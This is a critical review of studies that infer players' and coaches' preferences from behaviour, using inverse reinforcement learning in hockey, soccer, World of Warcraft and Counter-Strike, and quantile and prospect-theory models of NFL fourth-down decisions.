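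Luck is a further problem, because a hockey player who shoots usually doesn't score, whereas a taxi driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. Exact calculation is generally impractical when outcomes are random, so Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their algorithm weighs an option by averaging *e* raised to the reward across its possible outcomes, which gives too much weight to lucky results.

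Suppose a shot scores 10% of the time, a pass leads to nothing, and a player shoots 80% of the time. If he responds to average reward under the ordinary Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a goal must be worth 13.9 to him, because 0.1 × 13.9 is the logarithm of 4. Under the approximation, a goal need only be worth 3.4, because 0.1 × *e*^3.4 + 0.9 is about 4. An analyst who uses the approximation would therefore conclude from the same shots that he values goals a quarter as much.

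### A reward function without goals

Luo and colleagues found that the plain algorithm did not learn the importance of goals, which they attribute mainly to the rarity of goals. A game in their data has about 3,800 events and only a handful of goals. They split each game into sequences that end with a goal or with the end of the game, so a sequence contains at most one goal, while a team may return to the same region dozens of times. Feature matching finds weights that reproduce where players spend their time, and players spend almost no time scoring.

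Rarity may be only part of the explanation. The coarse states hide many of the choices that would show that players want to score, and the approximation for luck can shrink the weight on goals. Training was also unstable and never fully converged, so the final weights were not the best the method could have found.

Still, hockey should have been an easy case, because the players were experts, the record was huge, and the rules define the objective. An analyst who had the events but not the rulebook would have accepted a reward function that failed to capture that objective, since its fit to the data did not reveal the error.

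The researchers noticed because they knew the rules, and they put the goals in by hand. Their second version, IRL with domain knowledge, maximises the fit plus a *regulariser*, a term that favours reward functions close to a chosen one:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,e^{-\lVert r_\theta-r_K\rVert^2/2}$$

The chosen function *r_K* gives 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else, and the researchers set λ to 1. They also started the search from weights that reproduce *r_K*. Training became smoother and converged faster.

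The regulariser may have contributed little to this. It adds at most 1, and it shrinks rapidly as the two functions move apart. The learned rewards average 0.80 and the goal rewards average zero, and a gap that large across hundreds of states would make the term nearly zero. If the program follows the printed formula, the starting point probably mattered more.

Luo and colleagues compared the reward functions by computing the best policy for each and testing how well it reproduced real play. They used two measures, and lower values are better on both. The first, negative log-likelihood, is lower when the policy makes the observed sequences more probable. The second is the distance between real and simulated sequences.

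| Reward function | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from real play |
|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 185.0 | 13.37 |
| Plain IRL | 53.9 | 9.71 |
| IRL with domain knowledge | 49.5 | 7.77 |

Replacing the goal reward with a learned one improved the first measure by 131. Adding knowledge of goals improved it by another 4.4, so the goals contributed very little to the fit.

In a master's thesis on the same study, Luo (2020) concludes from these results that the recovered reward function is closer to the true one than the goal reward is. That does not follow, because very different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The comparison also favours the learned functions, because the researchers fitted the weights of those functions to the play and describe no held-out games for this test. The goal reward has no weights to fit.

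The discount factor further disadvantages the goal reward. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.9 per event, so a goal 20 events away counts for 12% of its value and a goal 50 events away for 0.5%. A team that wanted only goals and was this impatient would have almost no reason to start an attack from its own end. Real teams may want only goals but be much more patient. *Risk, Reward, and Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey Analytics*, a later chapter by Xu, Schulte and colleagues from the same group, again uses goals as the reward and does not discount them.

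The learned rewards were higher in states with a close score. The simplest explanation may be that close scores are common, in which case the rewards reflect how often those states occur rather than what teams want. Luo instead takes the pattern as a sign that both teams want to reduce the goal difference in order to win, but a team that leads by one surely doesn't want a tie. Because a goal ends a sequence, the score also cannot change during one, so no choice short of scoring can reveal a preference for one score over another.

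### Testing the reward function through player rankings

Nobody knows the true reward function of an NHL team, so Luo and colleagues tested their recovered function indirectly, by using it to rank players and comparing the rankings with standard statistics. The *impact* of an action is its action value minus the value of the situation in which the player took it. A player's score is the sum of the impacts of his actions over the season.

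With domain knowledge, these scores had higher correlations with 10 of the NHL's 14 standard statistics than scores from any other method tested. In the selected results below, defenders include goalkeepers, and points are goals plus assists.

| Statistic | Forwards, plain IRL | Forwards, with knowledge | Defenders, plain IRL | Defenders, with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 0.872 | 0.887 | 0.941 | 0.959 |
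| Goals | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| Assists | 0.855 | 0.882 | 0.809 | 0.852 |
| Points | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.841 | 0.865 |
| Points per game | 0.741 | 0.769 | 0.557 | 0.574 |

Plain IRL, which had not learned that goals matter, produced a ranking of forwards that correlates at 0.812 with goals scored. Adding the goals raised the correlation to 0.824. Because the correlation barely changes when goals are left out, it is weak evidence that the rest of the reward function is right. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over plain IRL is small, and take it as evidence that both versions give better rankings than a reward for goals alone.

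The correlation with games played suggests that the ranking's other correlations may come from playing time rather than skill. Suppose two equally good defenders play 80 and 40 games. The first will have about twice as many assists and shots, and twice the total impact if his impacts are positive on average. Almost any running total will correlate with almost any other for this reason. The new ranking also had the highest correlation with penalty minutes, which are one of the 14 "success measures" even though players get them for breaking the rules.

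Totals need not grow like this. If impact compared each action with the average action in the same situation, as the researchers describe it, good and bad actions would roughly cancel across the league, and an average player would stay near zero however often he played. The published totals don't look like that, since the ten best forwards score between 13,000 and 14,400. Luo's thesis leaves the baseline unclear. It describes the value of the situation as an average but defines it by the best available action, so no action could score above zero.

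Luo and colleagues considered dividing each total by the player's time on the ice but decided against it, arguing that ice time goes with ability, so dividing by it would shrink the differences between players. This is partly right. Coaches do give good players more time, and a general manager who wants to know who contributed most over a season may reasonably want a total. But ice time reflects the coach's judgement of a player, and counting the minutes again adds nothing to that judgement. To find out whether the reward function adds anything, one would have to compare players with the same ice time.

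The same problem affects the claim that the ranking is fair to defenders. The new ranking has 32 defenders in its top 50, while two older methods based on goals have none and one. Luo and colleagues see no obvious bias towards forwards, but a team's game lineup normally has twice as many forwards as defenders, so 32 out of 50 could just as well reflect a bias towards defenders. The ranking also puts Anze Kopitar, with 60 points, first among forwards, and Connor McDavid, with 116, eighth. That might reflect defensive work that points leave out, but the validation doesn't show whether it does.

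Luo and colleagues also found that the ranking was stable during the season, and Luo reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 between rankings from different seasons. Stability is desirable in a measure of ability, but a ranking that mostly reflected ice time would also be stable, because coaches tend to rely on the same players from year to year.

A harder test would be to calculate players' ratings per minute in the first half of a season and check whether they predict the teams' goal difference in the second half while those players are on the ice. Plain IRL should do noticeably worse on this test if information about goals matters.

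### What the weights mean for Bundesliga teams

*Inferring the Strategy of Offensive and Defensive Play in Soccer with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rahimian and Toka, 2022) estimates reward functions for German Bundesliga teams from match logs to explain when teams choose to play offensively or defensively. Its method, one of a gradient-based family, looks for weights under which small changes to a team's observed policy would bring the team no gain. These weights may not describe the team's actual thinking.

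The highest-ranked teams had their largest weights on features known before the match. The lowest-ranked teams had larger weights on features that change during it. Rahimian and Toka conclude that top teams plan strategically in advance, while bottom teams plan for the short term.

Differences in ability could produce the same pattern. A strong team can carry out its plan because its opponents seldom force it to change, while a weak team that planned just as carefully may have to abandon its plan after 20 minutes.

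Circumstances could also explain why the recovered weights differ between top and bottom teams. Suppose every coach in the league keeps to the plan while level or ahead and sends more players forward when behind. A top team that trails for a tenth of the season will seem to stick to its plan, while a bottom team that trails for half the season will seem to react to the score. A reward function flexible enough to express this shared rule would come out the same for both teams. A simple weighted sum can't express it exactly, so its weights partly reflect how often each team is losing.

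Comparing strong and weak teams in matched situations, such as when the score is level after an hour against a mid-table opponent, would remove some of this. If the weights still differed, planning would be a more convincing explanation, though ability could also explain the difference.

### Motives in World of Warcraft

Video games give researchers long records of players who may not be trying to win. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2018) studies World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game in which players explore, fight monsters and join lasting groups called guilds. Its data record the movements of more than 70,000 players on one server every ten minutes over three years. The players were ordinary subscribers rather than professionals, but the study shows what happens when the reward has several parts.

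Wang and colleagues defined five motives by hand, drawing on earlier surveys of players:

- Advancement is how fast a player gains levels compared with the average.
- Competition is the number of visits to areas where players fight each other.
- Relationship grows with the time spent in the current guild.
- Teamwork is the number of recent visits to areas suited to group play.
- Escapism combines the length of the latest session with the number of days in a row on which the player logged in.

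For each motive, they learned the action values of a player who cared about nothing else. They then searched for the mixture of the five under which the players' real choices came closest in value to the best available ones. The weights were 0.40 for advancement, 0.10 for competition, 0.21 for relationship, 0.16 for teamwork and 0.12 for escapism.

The mixture correctly predicted the player's next move 56.5% of the time, compared with 45.9% for a model in which players want only to advance. This is decent evidence that players have more than one motive. It is weaker evidence for the exact weights, because small random changes to them lowered accuracy only to 52.5%. Wang and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of always guessing that the player stays where he is.

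The researchers interpret the first weight to mean that advancement makes up 40% of players' motivation. However, the five motives have different units. If the researchers had counted visits to combat areas in pairs, the same behaviour would have given competition twice the weight relative to the other motives. Some comparisons between groups are also nearly circular. Guild members had a higher weight on relationship than other players, but the researchers measured relationship by time spent in a guild.

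The weights changed over time, most sharply around November 2008, when an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. The weight on advancement jumped, which Wang and colleagues describe as a rise in motivation. But players at level 70 could not advance before the expansion, so they may have wanted to just as much as they did afterward. A reward function is supposed to separate what players want from what the game lets them do, and it fails to do this if it shifts whenever their options change.

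Wang and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the method. Some players spend hundreds of hours on solo quests without gaining levels quickly. They may enjoy the quests or not know a faster way, but the method cannot separate these explanations because it assumes that players choose well.

### Training simulated players on a recovered reward

A recovered reward function can be useful even if it doesn't describe anyone's motives. *Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Relative Positional Information* (Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara, 2025) aims to make computer-controlled soccer players move like real ones. Programs trained on hand-written rewards for goals and shots tend to crowd around the ball and shoot too early.

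The researchers kept the hand-written rewards for events such as scoring, losing the ball and being offside, but reduced the reward for shooting in places where real players seldom shoot. They added a *positional reward*, a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the goal and the share of defenders nearby, and estimated the weights by feature matching on data from the Japanese J1 League. As in the hockey study, people set the value of a goal, and the algorithm estimated other rewards from the data.

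In simulated attacks with four attackers against eight defenders, programs trained with the new positional reward behaved more like real players than programs trained by the same learning method without it. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the gap between simulated and real positions fell from 0.158 to 0.060. The gap in the choice of actions fell from 0.406 to 0.262.

The recovered reward made the programs' shooting distance less realistic. On a scale where half the length of the pitch is 1, real players shot from an average of 0.245 from goal, programs with the recovered reward from 0.221, and programs without it from 0.255. One reason may be that Wakabayashi and colleagues estimated the weights from 102 attacks that ended in goals. Successful attacks probably include more close shots than attacks in general, so a program that copies them will tend to shoot from closer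 than players usually can.

Another weight seems to reflect the attackers' circumstances rather than their preferences. Two of the three attackers without the ball received a small positive reward for having defenders between them and the ball. Wakabayashi and colleagues note that the sign should be negative, since these attackers are supposed to be available for a pass. Defenders block passing lanes on purpose, so attackers often have a defender in the way even when they are trying to get open, and feature matching can produce a positive reward for this.

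### Reward as resemblance

*Scouting by Reward* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, differs from the earlier ones in that "reward" does not refer to anything the player wants. Yan, Yang and colleagues worked with the professional organisation FNATIC on the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. Clubs often look for someone who plays like a particular star, and ordinary performance ratings don't show who does.

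Yan and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five professionals by *generative adversarial imitation learning*. One network tries to imitate the professional, and a second, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a given move came from the real player. The reward for a move is

$$R(s,a)=-\log\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr)$$

A move gets a reward of 0.69 if the discriminator assigns it a 50% probability of being genuine, and 2.3 if the probability is 90%. A candidate's score is the average reward over his play. The formula ignores who wins the round, so a mistake typical of the star can get a higher reward than a brilliant move the star would never make.

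The scores also depend on the imitator being imperfect. If it copied the professional exactly, the discriminator could do no better than chance. Every move would then earn 0.69, and the reward would contain no information about style.

In a test on 50 short clips with names and other obvious clues removed, the system picked the correct professional from the five 84% of the time. Four analysts from the club averaged 57%, and guessing would give 20%. The analysts were better at grading degrees of similarity. Their scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the system. The test used one map and only five players, and the researchers could not hide the decorative skins on weapons and gloves, which may have revealed some identities.

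A club that wants a stand-in for its star may be right to measure how closely candidates resemble that player. But resemblance is a poor guide to whether a candidate would help the team win, because a player who made better decisions than the star would score lower for making them.

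## Risk preferences recovered from coaches' decisions

Luo and colleagues assumed that hockey players chose well and estimated what the players wanted. Sandholtz and colleagues also assumed that coaches chose well, but they fixed the reward in advance as points and estimated only how a coach weighs a risky option against a safe one. They applied this model to NFL fourth downs from the 2014 to 2022 seasons and found that coaches behave as if guarding against bad results.

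### Quantiles in place of averages

Each option on fourth down leads to a range of possible results. Sandholtz and colleagues value a result by the points scored on the play plus the average net points to come from the situation it leaves. They suppose that a coach looks at one *quantile* of these values instead of the average. List the possible results from worst to best. The τ-quantile is the value a coach reaches after going a share τ of the way up the list:

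$$Q_\tau(V)=\min\{x : P(V\le x)\ge\tau\}$$

The 0.5-quantile is the median. A coach with a τ of 0.3 picks the option with the highest 0.3-quantile, so he judges each option by a fairly bad outcome.

Here is an example with invented values.

| Option | Result | Chance | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | Fails | 45% | −1.8 |
| Go for it | Succeeds | 55% | 2.0 |
| Punt | Poor kick | 20% | −1.0 |
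| Punt | Ordinary kick | 60% | −0.3 |
| Punt | Excellent kick | 20% | 0.4 |

Going for it averages 0.29 points and punting averages −0.30. A coach with τ = 0.3 values going for it at −1.8 and punting at −0.3, so he punts. A coach with τ = 0.6 values going for it at 2.0 and punting still at −0.3, so he goes for it. The choice changes at τ = 0.45, which is the probability that the attempt fails.

*Quantile Maximization*, a theoretical paper on this kind of preference, places it between two familiar extremes. At the lowest quantile, a decision maker judges each option by its worst result, and at the highest, by its best. These preferences appeal to analysts because they have only one number to estimate. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* points out that the more common expected-utility models generally need a whole function to describe a person's attitude to risk.

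This simplicity is a drawback if, as seems likely, real coaches care about how much they stand to lose. Manski (1986) showed in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that a quantile maximiser's choices depend only on the order of the results, so stretching the values without reordering them does not change the choices. Suppose a failed attempt in the table were worth −6 points instead of −1.8. The average for going for it would fall to −1.6, but the coach with τ = 0.6 would still choose it. The coach with τ = 0.3 would still punt if success were worth 7 points.

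Sandholtz and colleagues illustrate the model with a real situation, fourth-and-4 at 38 yards from the end zone, where all three options are reasonable. A field goal attempt averaged 0.67 points, going for it 0.13, and a punt −0.1. A coach who maximised the average would try the field goal. A coach with a low quantile would punt, one with a middle quantile would kick the field goal, and one with a high quantile would go for it despite the lower average.

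They apply the quantile only to the immediate result of the fourth down and use averages for the rest of the game. Otherwise, a coach who was cautious on this play would have to be equally cautious on every later one. They find that implausible because they think coaches treat fourth downs differently from other plays.

### From decisions to a quantile

For each of 99 fourth-down states and each action, the researchers first counted how often the play led to each possible next state. They then calculated the value of every state as if two identical, average teams were playing a game that never ended. The starting position soon stops mattering, so these values are close to those over a real game. From the counts and values, they worked out the distribution of results for each action in each state, then took its quantiles and smoothed them across neighbouring states.

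For any τ, the researchers could now work out the best action in every state. They chose the τ that disagrees with the fewest real decisions, by minimising the loss

$$\ell(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[a_j\neq a^*_\tau(\sigma_j)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *a_j* is what the coach did in state σ_j, and *a\** is what a coach with that τ would do. The bracket is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they match, so the loss is the share of decisions the model gets wrong. When several values of τ tied, the researchers took the median. They repeated the procedure on 200 bootstrapped sets of games to measure the uncertainty.

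This loss gives a disagreement over a near-tie the same weight as one that loses a team three points. It also discards much of the information in how often coaches make each choice. Suppose coaches go for it on 45 of 100 plays in some state. Predicting a kick every time gives 45 errors and predicting an attempt every time gives 55, so the loss in that state is lower for a τ that predicts a kick. If coaches go for it on 55 plays instead, the loss is lower for a τ that predicts an attempt. A modest change in behaviour can therefore move the estimate a long way, while a larger change that doesn't cross the halfway mark may not move it at all.

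With one quantile for each half of the field, the model gets about 15% of decisions wrong. Many fourth downs are easy to predict, so this error rate is less impressive than it sounds.

### More caution near home, less each year

In the opponent's half, quantiles from 0.41 to 0.43 best fit the league's decisions. In a team's own half, quantiles from 0.02 to 0.36 and from 0.39 to 0.40 fit best. If the result of a punt were certain, a coach with τ = 0.42 would go for it only when his chance of succeeding was above 58%.

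The state leaves out the score and the clock, so Sandholtz and colleagues also sorted the plays into twenty bands of win probability and estimated the quantiles separately in each. Coaches accepted more risk in the opponent's half than in their own in every band except the highest. The difference shrank as winning became more likely, and above a win probability of about 80% it was no longer clear.

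Coaches whose teams had less than a 20% chance of winning also took clearly more risk in the fourth quarter than in the first three. At higher win probabilities, the quarter made almost no difference.

Estimated risk tolerance rose over the nine seasons in both halves of the field and at all levels of win probability, with the larger rise in the opponent's half. Coaches may have learned their real chances of success rather than come to like risk more. The model assumes that coaches know their true chances, so a coach who punts only because he underestimates a 60% chance of success gets a τ of 0.40 or less. If he learns the real success rates and starts going for it, his estimated τ rises above 0.40 even though his attitude to risk hasn't changed.

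The researchers also estimated quantiles for individual coaches with at least 25 decisions in each half of the field. Their estimates varied widely in the opponent's half. *Risk it or kick it?*, an article from Sandholtz's university, BYU, ranks Nick Sirianni of the Philadelphia Eagles as the sixth most risk-tolerant of 85 coaches and places Andy Reid of the Kansas City Chiefs near the middle. When their teams were likely to lose, about half the coaches took more risk in the opponent's half than a coach who maximised average points would. In their own half, no coach's median estimate was above that benchmark at any level of win probability.

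### Different coaches, same record

The range from 0.02 to 0.36 covers very different attitudes to risk. A coach at 0.02 judges each option by nearly its worst possible outcome, while one at 0.36 judges it by an outcome more than a third of the way up from the worst. The league's decisions in its own half fit both equally well. With only two realistic options and about fifty states there, many quantiles lead to the same decisions. Once a coach punts every time, his decisions can't show any further caution. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore report estimates only between 0.2 and 0.8, and note that the true uncertainty for a coach at either limit extends to 0 or 1.

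The researchers observe that coaches behave much alike in their own half and differ more in the opponent's. Coaches who behave alike may still have different attitudes to risk. For example, two coaches with quantiles of 0.05 and 0.30 could punt on all the same plays.

A second problem arises when the analyst lets the quantile vary across the field. With three regions, she could group the states by whether coaches there mostly go for it, punt, or try field goals, and give each region a quantile that predicts its usual action. This would minimize the model's error, so giving each of the 99 states its own quantile would not reduce it further. Many ways of dividing the field would fit equally well, so she could not determine from the data which was right.

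Sandholtz and colleagues therefore stopped at two regions. Even then there were 2^99 possible divisions, so they searched 344 simple ones. Splitting the field at the 40-yard line gave an error of 0.14999, and splitting at midfield gave 0.15002. They chose midfield because it is easier to interpret. But midfield also roughly separates the punts from the field goals, so the two quantiles may differ partly because coaches in each region are weighing an attempt against a different kind of kick.

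### A check with a known objective

The study includes a decision maker whose aim is known. Ben Baldwin's "4th Down Bot", as Sandholtz and colleagues call it, always recommends the option with the highest estimated chance of winning. Its software estimates how many yards an attempt will gain and how each kick will turn out. The software leaves out some things a coach would consider, including the kicker's identity and the weather, according to its documentation, nflverse's *nfl4th*.

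The researchers estimated the bot's quantiles by treating its recommendations as a coach's decisions. Since the bot has the same objective everywhere on the field, they expected it to show the same risk tolerance in both halves. Instead it appeared more risk-tolerant in the opponent's half, as the coaches did, though at some win probabilities the difference between halves was smaller for the bot than for the coaches.

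They suggest two possible reasons. One is that better teams have more of their fourth downs in the opponent's half, so selection bias may distort the recorded success rates by different amounts in the two halves. The other is that a single quantile may not capture the complicated interactions between inputs in Baldwin's win probability model.

I think there is a simpler reason, which would remain even with perfect data. A decision maker who maximises an average requires a different chance of success in different places, because the stakes differ. Romer's estimates are enough to show this. A first down is worth about zero on a team's own 15-yard line and roughly a point more for every 18 yards beyond that. Suppose that a successful attempt gains five yards, a failed one gains none, and a punt reliably leaves the opponent on its own 30 when the team kicks from its own 30, and on its own 12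 when the team kicks from the opponent's 40.

| Ball on | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Punt | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own 30 | 1.11 | −3.06 | −0.83 | 53% |
| Opponent's 40 | 2.78 | −1.39 | 0.17 | 37% |

A coach who maximises average points will accept up to a 47% chance of failure on his own 30 and up to 63% on the opponent's 40. A quantile maximiser facing these options accepts any chance of failure below τ, wherever the ball is. An analyst who described the first coach as a quantile maximiser would have to give him a τ of 0.47 on his own 30 and 0.63 on the opponent's 40, even though he has the same aim and is risk-neutral in both places. The bot maximises win probability instead of points, but its break-even chance also varies with field position.

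This means a higher quantile in the opponent's half is weak evidence that coaches are more willing to take risks there. It also means 0.5 is not a neutral point. On the opponent's 40 in this example, a coach with τ = 0.5 is quite cautious, because he turns down attempts that would succeed 45% of the time when the break-even chance is 37%.

Comparing coaches with the bot in the same half and at the same win probability avoids much of this problem. Coaches took less risk than the bot in both halves at almost all win probabilities. The main exception was in the opponent's half when a team had less than a 5% chance of winning, where coaches took about as much risk as the bot. The gap was largest in a team's own half at low win probabilities, which is better evidence of extra caution there than the coaches' quantiles alone. The size of the gap is less certain because the bot learned from data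 with rounded distances and self-selected attempts, which Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge may make coaches look more cautious than they are.

### Whether more tolerant coaches gain more points

Sandholtz and colleagues next asked whether caution reduces the points a team gains. For each coach and season, they calculated the average points gained per fourth down, separately for each half of the field and three ranges of win probability. They dropped averages based on fewer than 25 decisions, which left 622 averages. They then regressed these on the estimated quantile, the team's overall strength that season and the half of the field.

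The coefficient on the quantile was 0.769, with a standard error of 0.138. A coach whose τ is higher by 0.1 therefore tends to gain about 0.08 points more per fourth down. The three variables together explain about 6% of the variation. The coefficient was 0.476 in an earlier draft, which used 508 averages, so its size depends considerably on how the researchers set up the analysis. They conclude that excessive caution is associated with worse results, which agrees with earlier research on fourth downs.

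Both sides of this regression come from the same plays. The coach's choices on a set of fourth downs determine his quantile, and the results of those fourth downs determine the points gained. Anything unrecorded that makes an attempt more attractive and more likely to succeed will raise both the quantile and the points gained.

The rounding of distances provides an example. Suppose two coaches each face 40 plays listed as fourth-and-1, and both go for it with inches to gain and kick otherwise. The first has inches to gain on 30 of the plays and the second on 10, so the first goes for it 75% of the time and the second 25%. The first therefore gets a higher quantile. He also gains more points, because more of his plays were easier than the record shows. The regression would attribute the difference in points to boldness, even though both coaches follow the same rule.

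Controlling for overall team strength wouldn't remove this. It also wouldn't account for a team with ordinary results but an unusually good short-yardage play, whose coach has good reason to go for it often. Estimating each coach's quantile from half of his games and measuring points gained in the other half would keep a lucky run of short distances from affecting both measures, but a lasting advantage such as a good short-yardage play would still affect both.

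The standard error is probably also too small, because the model treats the averages as independent even though one coach can contribute up to six per season. The association may still be partly causal, since other studies with different methods also find that coaches kick too often, but this regression adds little to their evidence.

### Gains and losses on kickoffs

An older study, *Are NFL Coaches Risk and Loss Averse?* (Urschel and Zhuang, 2011), instead estimated coaches' attitudes to risk from their decisions on kickoffs, the kicks that restart play after a score. The kicking team normally sends the ball far downfield. It can also try to recover the ball itself with a short "onside" kick, at the risk of giving the opponent a much better position. If a long kick reaches the end zone, the receiving team can run it out or accept a "touchback", which at the time put the ball safely on its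 20-yard line.

Hough (2011) reported in *What NFL Coaches and Investors Have In Common* that Urschel watched all 267 games of the 2009 season and took notes on 2,592 kickoffs. The receiving team averaged 1.39 points on the next possession after a regular kickoff but 0.88 after a surprise onside kick. Even so, onside kicks of all kinds made up 2% of kickoffs.

To explain this, Urschel and Zhuang used *prospect theory*, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, here zero points. They estimated a risk coefficient of 0.66 and a loss coefficient of 1.55. In the usual form of the theory, these give

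$$u(x)=x^{0.66}\ \text{for gains},\qquad u(x)=-1.55\,|x|^{0.66}\ \text{for losses}$$

Gaining seven points then has a value of 3.6, and losing seven has a value of -5.6. A coach with these preferences would need a 61% chance of winning to accept a gamble that would gain or lose him seven points. He is also cautious when he can only gain. To give up three certain points for a chance at seven, he would need a 57% chance of success, while a coach who cared only about average points would need 43%.

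Both studies portray coaches as cautious, but in different ways. The prospect-theory coach responds to the size of a loss. With the invented values in the first table, he goes for it when failure means losing 1.8 points and punts when it means losing 6, whereas the quantile coach with τ = 0.6 goes for it both times. An analyst could therefore test the two models against each other on plays with similar chances of success but very different stakes, though Sandholtz and colleagues fit only the quantile model.

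The kickoff evidence is thin. If surprise onside kicks were no better than regular ones, chance would still produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 68% of the time. If they were no better, coaches who seldom tried them gave up nothing, and a special aversion to losses is not needed to explain their choices. Surprise kicks also work partly because they are rare, so their average of 0.88 would probably fall if teams used them often.

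The touchback decisions are hard to interpret too. Players who ran the ball out got past the 26-yard line on average, six yards better than a touchback, and lost a fumble on 2% of returns. They returned about three kicks for every two touchbacks. Hough concluded that they should have run more, but returners presumably ran when they saw room, so the other kicks may have been worse opportunities. Urschel and Zhuang judged that coaches were not excessively cautious in these decisions. Hough also noted that the player with the ball sometimes decides without consulting anyone, so the choice may reflect his attitude to risk instead of his coach's.

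Urschel and Zhuang suspected that coaches depart from the best strategy partly because of their attitude to risk and partly because they optimise imperfectly. The quantile study does not account for imperfect optimisation, so any mistakes coaches make also affect its estimate of their risk preference.

### Does the quantile say why?

Sandholtz and colleagues conclude that their method can show why coaches decide as they do, including values the coaches may be unable to put into words. But they write that the quantile objective almost certainly doesn't describe any coach perfectly, given influences such as conformity and past experience. Sandholtz told BYU that coaches think about their reputation with owners, managers and fans, and that the model accounts for these concerns through each coach's risk parameter.

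A coach who fears criticism, underestimates his chances or knows that his quarterback is hurt will kick more and get a lower τ. The parameter therefore accounts for these influences in the sense that they affect its value, but it doesn't identify which of them is responsible.

A simple oversight can also make a coach look risk-averse. On Romer's fourth down at the 2-yard line, a coach who compares only the immediate points, and forgets that a failed attempt would leave the opponent in poor field position, may well kick. Because the attempt fails 55% of the time, a τ of 0.4 also predicts the kick. The analyst would then mistake the coach's oversight for a preference for safety.

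If coaches are cautious on fourth down because they generally prefer safety, they should be cautious in other decisions too. There is some evidence that they are. Sandholtz and colleagues cite several studies which found that teams pass too seldom, and passing is riskier than running. But their own model assumes that coaches treat risk differently on fourth downs, and their estimates vary with the half of the field, the win probability and the season. They also cite Roach and Owens, who found that earlier fourth-down failures in a game affect a coach's later decisions more than earlier successes do. The failures probably change his opinion of his offence more than his basic attitude to risk.

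The quantile is still a useful summary of a coach's behaviour. It lets an analyst compare coaches on one scale and should predict their decisions reasonably well while conditions stay the same. But to predict what a coach would do under a more patient owner, or with better information, the analyst needs to know which of these reasons made him cautious.

Mike McCarthy appears twice in the study because he coached both Green Bay and Dallas. In games that either side could still win, his estimated τ for the opponent's half was in the more cautious half of the league at Green Bay and near the top at Dallas. He may have changed his mind about risk, learned from the published research, followed the rest of the league, or found that his new employer expected something different, any of which would raise his τ.

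## Evidence from changed incentives and rules

When Mike McCarthy moved to Dallas, too many things changed at once for anyone to tell what made him bolder. An analyst learns more when only one thing changes for a coach.

A change helps an analyst choose between rival explanations only if they predict different responses to it. Suppose one coach punts because he fears blame and another because he underestimates his chance of succeeding if he goes for it. If their owners promised not to punish failed attempts, only the first coach would punt less, so the analyst could tell them apart. If each team instead signed a blocker who raised both the true chance and the coach's estimate of it by 20 percentage points, both coaches would start going for it, and the analyst still couldn't tell which explanation applied to which coach.

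### Coaches who may lose their jobs

In *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, Owens and Roach (2018) used historical data to predict from preseason information how likely a college head coach was to be fired or promoted after the season. They then related these predictions, along with other data, to his fourth-down decisions. Coaches who were more likely to be fired attempted fewer conversions, and those more likely to be promoted attempted more.

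A general dislike of risk or a general underestimate of success rates could explain why coaches kick too often, but not why the least secure coaches kick most. The result is also evidence against the idea that a coach with little to lose will gamble. If only wins can save his job, he should make whichever choice wins more often. He may kick instead because he expects his employers to punish a defeat more harshly when it follows a failed attempt. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.4 for such a defeat makes the coach punt. With a penalty of 0.2, going for it is worth 0.73 − 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.68, more than the 0.65 for a punt, so he goes for it.

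Team quality could produce the same pattern. Coaches mostly lose their jobs because their teams lose, and weak teams convert less often. Suppose going for it is the better choice whenever it has more than a 50% chance of success, and that strong teams succeed 58% of the time and weak ones 44%. Coaches who care only about winning will go for it with strong teams and kick with weak ones. The coaches of the weak teams will also be the likeliest to be fired. An analyst who applied the average success rate of 51% to everyone would even conclude that the insecure coaches were making mistakes. (Weak teams also trail more often, which forces them into more attempts, so the bias could run the other way in a study that ignored the score.)

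Because Owens and Roach predicted job security before the season, that season's failed attempts cannot have caused the insecurity. But a losing record the year before predicts both a firing and a weak offence. Caution may also cause insecurity over several years, if coaches who kick too often lose games as a result. In MTSU News' *'MTSU On the Record' guest considers coaches' options in 4th-down conversion study* (2020), Roach said coaches are too conservative even after accounting for distance and score, but neither measures how good an offence is.

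A better test would follow one coach before and after a contract extension, or compare a new coach on a long contract with an established coach on a short one when their teams are equally bad. Without such a test, the study supports fear of blame as an explanation but doesn't establish it.

### Reactions to earlier attempts

A coach's job security and his team's quality hardly change during a game. Roach and Owens (2024), in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, studied how NFL coaches respond to their earlier fourth-down attempts in the same game. Coaches reacted more strongly to failures than to successes, and the reaction to failures led to worse decisions later in the game. Most of the effect came from coaches with a background in offence.

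Some reaction to a failed attempt is reasonable, because failure is weak evidence that the defence is playing well. Suppose a coach thinks his chance of converting is 60% on a good day and 45% on a bad one, and that both are equally likely, so his initial estimate is 52.5%. By Bayes' rule, a failure should lower it to 51.3% and a success should raise it to 53.6%. A coach who learned correctly would therefore react only slightly, and about equally to failures and successes.

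A stable attitude to risk doesn't explain the pattern either, since it should not change between the first quarter and the third. Roach and Owens favour the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to think an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. Coaches closely involved in the offence may remember its failures more vividly. But the researchers point out that these coaches may also be more accountable for those plays. A second failure in one game probably brings more criticism than the first, so fear of blame could produce the same pattern.

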